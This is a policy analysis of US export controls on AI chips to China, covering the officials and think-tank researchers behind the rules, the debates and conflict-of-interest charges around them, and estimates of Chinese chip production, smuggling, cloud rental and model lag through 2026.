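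### Why the officials went beyond the CSET papers

Khan's plan had left ordinary Chinese companies free to buy chips. He and his former colleagues later helped produce a rule that restricted those purchases, partly because of what they had come to believe about compute.

In 2020 OpenAI researchers published what are known as scaling laws. They found that each tenfold increase in the compute used to train a language model cuts its prediction error by about the same percentage. GPT-3 followed in May. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that these two results convinced him and others about to join the administration that compute was central to AI, though in 2021 they couldn't prove it to anyone else.

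The NSC team took the idea a step further. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, it assumed an "exponential correlation" between compute and capability, so that small restrictions made early would have large effects later. That overstates the scaling laws, which show steady but diminishing returns. The argument works better as one about growth over time. Suppose two countries start level, one doubles its compute every year, and controls hold the other to growth of 50 per cent. After five years the second has less than a quarter as much as the first. (These rates are only an illustration.)

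The same belief weakened the case for what officials called the "n minus 2" policy, the old policy of staying about two generations ahead in chips. If capability depended on total compute, China could make up for older chips by using more of them. Khan and Mann estimated that this would cost far more than using newer chips, but a government might pay for it even though few companies would.

Sullivan announced the change in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said that being "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Chhabra defended this as a return to older practice in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025. He argued that the West had not tried to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind, and that aiming for a two-generation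 lead became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no rival planning to fight it.

Chhabra also explained why the officials had stopped trying to separate civilian from military buyers. He thought it safe to assume that China's armed forces and intelligence services would get any useful technology that Chinese companies had. He therefore considered some harm to ordinary trade unavoidable, and he was willing to accept more of it the more transformative AI might be. Khan's plan had treated chips as commercial goods with a few dangerous customers, whereas the officials of 2022 considered a large quantity of compute in China dangerous whoever held it.

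The reasons BIS published for the rule in the Federal Register were narrower than what its White House colleagues had in mind. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that officials had cited uses such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that these reasons were true and enough to justify the rule without any belief in human-level AI. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that language models had been a big focus. He said weapons modelling was the easiest use for people to understand at the time, but took too few chips for export controls to make much difference.

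In other respects Chhabra still reasoned much as the CSET papers had. At a Brookings event on 30 September 2022, transcribed as *Global China*, he said it made no sense to restrict technology that China could copy overnight or buy from a foreign firm instead, so he called a multilateral approach "really crucial". A week later the United States acted alone, which Estevez described at the time as a "down payment" to show the allies that Washington would bear some of the cost.

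### The Treasury's case against

The most vocal opposition came from the Treasury, where Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. A former senior Treasury official told the Carnegie Endowment researchers that the disagreement stemmed from different worldviews. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. They thought the United States would have some leverage in later negotiations about AI if Chinese AI ran on American hardware. They also thought that cutting off the chips would lead Beijing to build up its own industry, and that China might end up nearly as capable and no longer dependent.

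CSET's own research gave this side some support, since Flynn and Khan had both argued against a broad ban on chips. But both had thought equipment controls could stop China from replacing the chips it could no longer buy, and the NSC relied on this part of their work.

The NSC's other answer was that China's dependence would not last, because Xi Jinping was already trying to replace foreign chips and software. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that China usually bought a product until it could make it, then pushed out the foreign supplier. He also thought the first Trump administration's measures against China's ZTE and Huawei had already made it unwise for Beijing to rely on America. If he is right, the leverage the Treasury hoped to keep was mostly gone by 2021.

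Biden sided with the NSC. Two former White House officials told the Carnegie Endowment researchers that he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. Officials still responded to the opposition by choosing a more cautious start, with updates about once a year. Buchanan, who calls his view "maximalist", told ChinaTalk that he would have limited high-bandwidth memory earlier, introduced the performance density test in 2022 instead of 2023, and perhaps used the foreign direct product rule to impose a near-total ban on chipmaking equipment without waiting for the Dutch and Japanese.

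### Who worked on the later rules

In 2023 the departments argued for months over how powerful a chip Nvidia could sell to China. One of four former officials who described the debate to The Wire China said that Raimondo's department proposed allowing a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits, and that the White House and three other agencies rejected this. Raimondo supported other parts of the 2023 rule, including its extension to more countries. Khan worked for the Secretary of Commerce at some point, but without dates for that post, the public record doesn't show whether he was there for this dispute or which side he took.

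The evidence about individuals gets thinner with each rule.

| Rule | CSET alumni in government | Part attributed to named people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chhabra, Buchanan, Khan (exact dates unknown); Matheny until June 2022 | Chhabra coordinated the departments and, with McGuire, led the study of chokepoints; Buchanan and Khan were in the group that pressed for the controls |
| October 2023 | Chhabra, Buchanan; Khan's post uncertain | Buchanan speaks of the density test as something "we used"; Raimondo's department proposed a looser limit |
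| December 2024 | Chhabra, Buchanan; Khan's post uncertain | No alumnus named; Buchanan regrets that the memory controls came so late |
| January 2025 (AI Diffusion Framework) | Chhabra, Buchanan; Khan's post uncertain | No alumnus named; Michael Horowitz of the Defense Department worked on it, and Estevez ran BIS |

The gap matters most for the AI Diffusion Framework, the broadest of the four. Horowitz is a University of Pennsylvania professor and, according to Breaking Defense (2025), a former senior Pentagon official with a special focus on AI. He described the problem to The Wire China as a trade-off: the more American chips are abroad, the more of them may reach China, but tighter limits leave markets that Chinese companies could fill. Estevez told The Wire China in a 2026 interview that he "wasn't a big fan" of some factors in the rule, but he thought its overall method was good.

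The Carnegie Endowment study quotes a former official who compared the planned limits on large clusters of chips abroad to "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers", and it cites two former White House officials for this passage. So the idea had support in the White House, and Chhabra and Buchanan probably had something to do with it. None of these accounts describes what either of them did.

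### Did effective altruists write the policy?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many are also longtermists, who believe the distant future matters greatly in moral terms and therefore put great weight on risks of human extinction, including from AI. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, has close ties to the movement.

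Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) that longtermists had been "key players" in the October 2022 decision. He went further in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), writing that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. His reasons were that senior White House figures had come from CSET, had written about using export controls to hold back Chinese AI, and were well placed to dictate what the controls contained.

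Some effective altruists conceded part of this in a forum discussion, *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*. One agreed that CSET had been "a major contributor" to the controls, and thought that whether this was good depended on one's view of the risk from AI. Another objected to defending longtermism's reputation by denying that such people were longtermists. Neither comment is evidence about what happened inside the White House.

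Davis was right about the careers, and later interviews confirm that the alumni had a large part in the first rule. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that many of them had written about the theory in 2019 and 2020. But the claim that the policy was "directed by CSET" is harder to support, because the staff had instructions from the transition onwards, worked under Sullivan, and needed Biden's approval over the objections of three departments or agencies. The blanket refusal to sell advanced chips also contradicts what CSET had published, which counts against the idea that officials simply carried out the centre's papers. It doesn't count against the alumni's personal influence, since they could have changed their minds.

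There is even less evidence about motive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In these accounts, Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan are linked to effective altruism mainly through the source of CSET's funding. Chhabra and Buchanan cite China's military and the importance of compute as the reasons for the policy, and many people with no interest in longtermism share those reasons. They may have had other reasons too, given Chhabra's remark about choosing the argument that was easiest to understand.

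The controls also had origins outside CSET. The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but suppliers could still sell it goods made outside the United States. The administration responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule. It also pressed the Dutch government to stop sales of EUV machines. McGuire told The Wire China that analysts had found the chokepoint, while the Trump administration had shown that the government had the legal tools to use it. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan says Trump's officials "pioneered this kind of choke point technology restriction". Chhabra and Estevez both single out the work of Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser. Biden's officials have a reason to stress continuity, because it makes their policy look bipartisan, but the Huawei and EUV measures are on the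 public record.

NSCAI recommended export controls on China in a 2021 report. Matheny had worked at both NSCAI and CSET, so NSCAI wasn't a wholly separate source of the idea. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the two were the most influential institutions outside government on these policies. The Pentagon had its own reason to want controls, because it feared that China's armed forces were catching up.

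Given these precedents and allies, the Biden administration would probably have tightened chip controls to some degree no matter who ran the technology directorate. The alumni most plausibly contributed speed, technical detail and the decision to target AI in particular, a month before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention.

### Money and later employers

The Washington Examiner makes a separate charge of conflicts of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. Moskovitz was also a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. At about that time, Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.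 In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Senator Ted Cruz argued that AI fellows hired in this way might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls.

Buchanan replied that he had followed the law and the ethics requirements, and that he took direction only from Biden and senior White House officials. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

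CSET's researchers published their main chip proposals between December 2019 and January 2021, before Anthropic's first funding round, so Moskovitz's investment in the company cannot have prompted them. The investment could still have given CSET's main donor a financial interest in the policy once the alumni were in office. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

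Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic, which favours strict controls. His new job is weak evidence of why he acted as he did in 2021 and 2022, but it gives him a professional interest in defending the controls, and he gave the ChinaTalk interview after taking it. The other three went to research institutions. Matheny runs RAND, Buchanan is at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies, and Khan is at the Institute for Progress and still argues against selling China more powerful chips.

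## What the controls did to Chinese AI

Several of the people who now assess the controls helped design them or argued for them beforehand. Chris McGuire, who led the search for chokepoints with Chhabra, is at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Ryan Fedasiuk, who co-wrote CSET's 2020 paper on alliances, is at the American Enterprise Institute, also a think tank. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, had no part in the rules and publishes its calculations, but CSET's main funder has supported it too. The chipmakers have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell to China and Huawei gains if customers believe its chips are nearly as good as Nvidia's.

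### How many AI chips China makes

Researchers compare chips by measuring them in H100-equivalents. A chip that does half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire compared Huawei's published plans with Nvidia's. Even on production assumptions he considered aggressive, Huawei would make about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. For 2025 he assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips, while the US Commerce Department had forecast 200,000 for all of China.

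Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 was also 800,000, so the government's forecast was probably far too low. But the share of computing power hardly changed, because Nvidia's chips are much faster. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's figures for 2026.

| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
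| Best chip, trillions of 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 | 13,500 |

That gives Huawei just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, or 6 per cent at the upper end of the error range. In its full study, Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck. Half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use slower memory. Another 510,000 need foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, which leaves about 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

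Huawei compares better with Nvidia when price is taken into account. If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it can move as much data to and from memory each second, per dollar, as Nvidia's B300. That speed helps when a model is answering users.

Chinese companies other than Huawei also make AI chips. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) describes a chip from Iluvatar CoreX that beat Nvidia's H200 on selected measures, though the results came from Iluvatar itself.

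### The older lithography machines

CSET had wanted to deny China both EUV and immersion lithography machines. The Netherlands restricted the newer immersion models in September 2023 and older ones a year later. In the meantime Chinese companies bought heavily. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) puts their share of ASML's immersion sales in 2024 at 70 per cent, or about 90 machines.

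An immersion machine can't print the finest features of an advanced chip in one pass, so factories expose the same layer two, three or four times. A 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of its layers need these repeated exposures. Every extra pass costs money and adds a chance of error. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, and that as few as 20 per cent of SMIC's 5 nm chips work.

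Even so, they calculate that the 90 machines could process several million 7 nm wafers a year. This is an upper limit because it assumes the machines never stop, but Huawei needs far fewer wafers. A wafer holds about 80 large AI processors. If only 20 per cent of them work, Huawei would need about 100,000 wafers to meet its target of 1.6 million processors for 2026.

Lithography machines are therefore probably not what limits Huawei today, which fits Epoch AI's finding about memory. If so, a ban on new machines would do little in the short run. Fedasiuk and Torres also propose a ban on servicing, which could matter sooner because the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML.

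### The view from above Horinger

Satellite images offer another way to measure Chinese compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye measured the rooftop cooling units, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside.

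Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100s, with an uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000. It projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times the capacity of the central estimate and eight times that of the top of the range. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

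### How far behind the models are

The best open models, meaning those with downloadable weights, are Chinese, so researchers often use the lag of open models to measure China's lag. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 open models have trailed the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, by an average of four months on its capabilities index.

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and by eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the private benchmarks probably measure the lag more accurately. All these figures leave out models that companies have not released.

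The trend is awkward for defenders of the controls. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at nearly ten months in December 2024 and 2 to 3.5 months more recently, while the gap in chip production stayed enormous.

### Why a large gap in compute can mean a few months

Part of the explanation is the growth in compute used to train leading models, which McGuire puts at a factor of 4.2 a year. If its compute grew at that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's current level in about 19 months.

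Training methods improve as well. If they tripled what everyone gets from the same chips each year (an illustrative rate), effective compute would grow 12.6-fold a year. A tenfold compute disadvantage would then put a laboratory 11 months behind, and a threefold disadvantage five months. A laboratory with all of Horinger would be about a year behind one with all of Colossus 2.

The measured lags are mostly shorter than that, likely for several reasons. Chinese laboratories use foreign chips as well as Huawei's. They can also read published research and train their models on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. Following also costs less than leading, because the leader has to pay for the experiments that fail.

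Benchmarks also don't measure whether a company can serve its models to hundreds of millions of people, which is much of what compute is for. A company can have enough chips to train a strong model but too few to serve it at that scale. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. A shortage of chips may eventually affect the quality of the models too. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from users. A company with few chips can serve fewer users, so it can collect less feedback.

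### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model brought Chinese AI wide attention in January 2025, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. The fund built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the controls.

DeepSeek reported training V3, the model R1 was built on, with 2,048 H800s for about eight weeks. The H800 was an H100 with slower links between chips and, like the A800, needed no licence until October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links by setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. The company put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments.

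V3 was therefore mainly a product of the gap in the first rule, and is poor evidence that Chinese companies could do without American chips. Whether all of DeepSeek's chips were legal is disputed. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that the company had large numbers of H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China, and had tried to get more through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

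DeepSeek has often named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in a December 2025 technical paper. These statements are some of the best evidence that the controls hurt, since a company gains little by telling investors and customers that it is short of chips. DeepSeek's researchers also found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100.

DeepSeek now plans to use Huawei's newer chips on a large scale. In *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, Gerke describes a planned cluster of 950DTs that would draw about a gigawatt. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the next building at Horinger, a gigawatt would power about 560,000 of these chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so DeepSeek will have to wait for its chips or share them.

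Training new models on such chips is also difficult. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years. But Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

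### Stockpiled, smuggled and rented compute

The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because Chinese AI has never depended only on what the rules allowed into the country. According to McGuire, TSMC breached the controls by making nearly three million processors for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. Huawei also stockpiled memory from Samsung before the December 2024 rule. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up these stocks in 2026, so the controls may constrain Chinese AI more in 2027 than they did in 2025.

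Smugglers also bring finished chips into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into the country in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it.

Renting computing power abroad is the biggest channel, and until November 2026 it was largely legal. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), on the Russian site ServerNews, cites the South China Morning Post and puts the foreign cloud capacity available to China at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese companies rent more computing power abroad than Huawei produces in a year.

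BIS acted on this with an interim final rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Khan had suggested in 2021 that large cloud purchases should require licences. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Framework. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the NSC had written the rule, a change from the Biden years, when the Treasury led the opposition to chip controls.

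### Chip sales since January 2025

The Trump administration has changed its mind about direct sales more than once. It stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025 it announced that it would also approve the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing H200 applications case by case.

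Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Yet in July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

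By then Beijing was the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

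On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Officials in Washington remain divided. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled new limits on Nvidia's sales that Trump had approved three times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks no further restrictions are necessary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

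### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on merit. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, made this case about Huawei in *Backfire* (2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits. Its most dramatic example is the 7 nm processor that SMIC made for a Huawei phone in 2023.

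That example is weaker than it looks, because SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, when analysts identified one, three months before the first rule. Beijing had also set up a national chip fund in 2014 and published targets for self-sufficiency in 2015. These events are consistent with Chhabra's reply to the Treasury that China would push out foreign suppliers whatever Washington did.

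Beijing's treatment of the H200 also at least partly supports him. McGuire thought in 2025 that China had refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic, to get better chips. The United States then offered better chips, and Beijing still kept most of them out. It may be holding out for even better ones, but the simpler explanation is that it wants to protect Huawei's market. The critics can answer that Beijing learned not to rely on Nvidia from years of American restrictions, and nothing in the record rules that out.

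The controls probably changed the behaviour of private companies most. These companies had preferred Nvidia and now had reason to help Huawei improve its chips and software. So far this has not produced enough chips, and Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei cannot meet orders at home. More demand does little for Huawei while it is short of memory and advanced factories, but over a decade the revenue could pay for the Chinese machines and memory that would end the shortage. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, so it is still unclear whether the Treasury's old worry will prove right.

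### CSET's forecasts against the record

| Forecast | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China will very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade (2019) | Holding, with three years left. Epoch AI expects no advanced Chinese machines until after 2030 |
| Without foreign equipment, Chinese factories will fall back to 90 nm (2019) | Untested. Factories kept their foreign machines and bought more |
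| Broader chip controls without stricter equipment controls will lead China to make its own chips (2020) | Partly right. Huawei's output has grown fast, but a third of its 2026 chips need stockpiled or smuggled memory |
| The EUV ban will keep Chinese factories from getting past 7 nm (2020) | Nearly right. SMIC is working on a 5 nm process, at high cost |
| China will have no commercial EUV machine for at least a decade (2021) | Holding, with four years left. Reuters reported a prototype in December 2025 that had not yet made working chips |
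| China might fail to maintain its 14 nm and 28 nm lines (2021) | Wrong so far, though ASML still services machines in China |
| Equipment makers will lose revenue in the near term | Wrong for ASML, which made over a third of its 2024 revenue in China |
| China might restrict gallium or rare earths, but drastic action against foreign companies is unlikely (2021) | Right about the metals: gallium in 2023, rare earths in 2025. China also barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron in 2023 |

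The researchers were most accurate about how hard the machines are to copy. Their forecasts of what companies would do were less accurate, largely because they had assumed that allies would act quickly and together. The Dutch rules came late, giving Chinese factories two years to buy machines, so ASML's sales rose when the forecast had predicted a fall.

### The harm to American chip firms

Khan's warning that broad chip controls would do American chip designers irreparable damage has not come true for Nvidia. McGuire puts China's share of the company's revenue before the controls at 20 to 25 per cent. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) reported in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國* that licensed data-centre chips for China brought in $2.4 billion, or 2.1 per cent of revenue, in the quarter that ended in October 2026. But Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, twice as much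 as a year earlier and more than four times its revenue for the whole fiscal year when the controls began.

The sudden stop to H20 sales in April 2025 cost Nvidia a $4.5 billion charge for chips it couldn't sell. Its larger loss is the sales it might have made. If China still supplied 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, on top of everything it sells elsewhere, those sales would be about $28 billion a quarter. This is an upper limit, because Nvidia can barely meet American demand and would have had to take many of those chips from other customers. Khan couldn't have known in January 2021 that an AI boom would create a second market larger than the first, and his warning would look better if that boom ended.

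American equipment makers have a stronger complaint. Toolmakers in other countries used the unilateral American controls to win business from Chinese customers, according to a report on The Republic of Agora (2024), a website that republishes policy research. Khan had wanted every supplier country to join the controls partly to prevent this.
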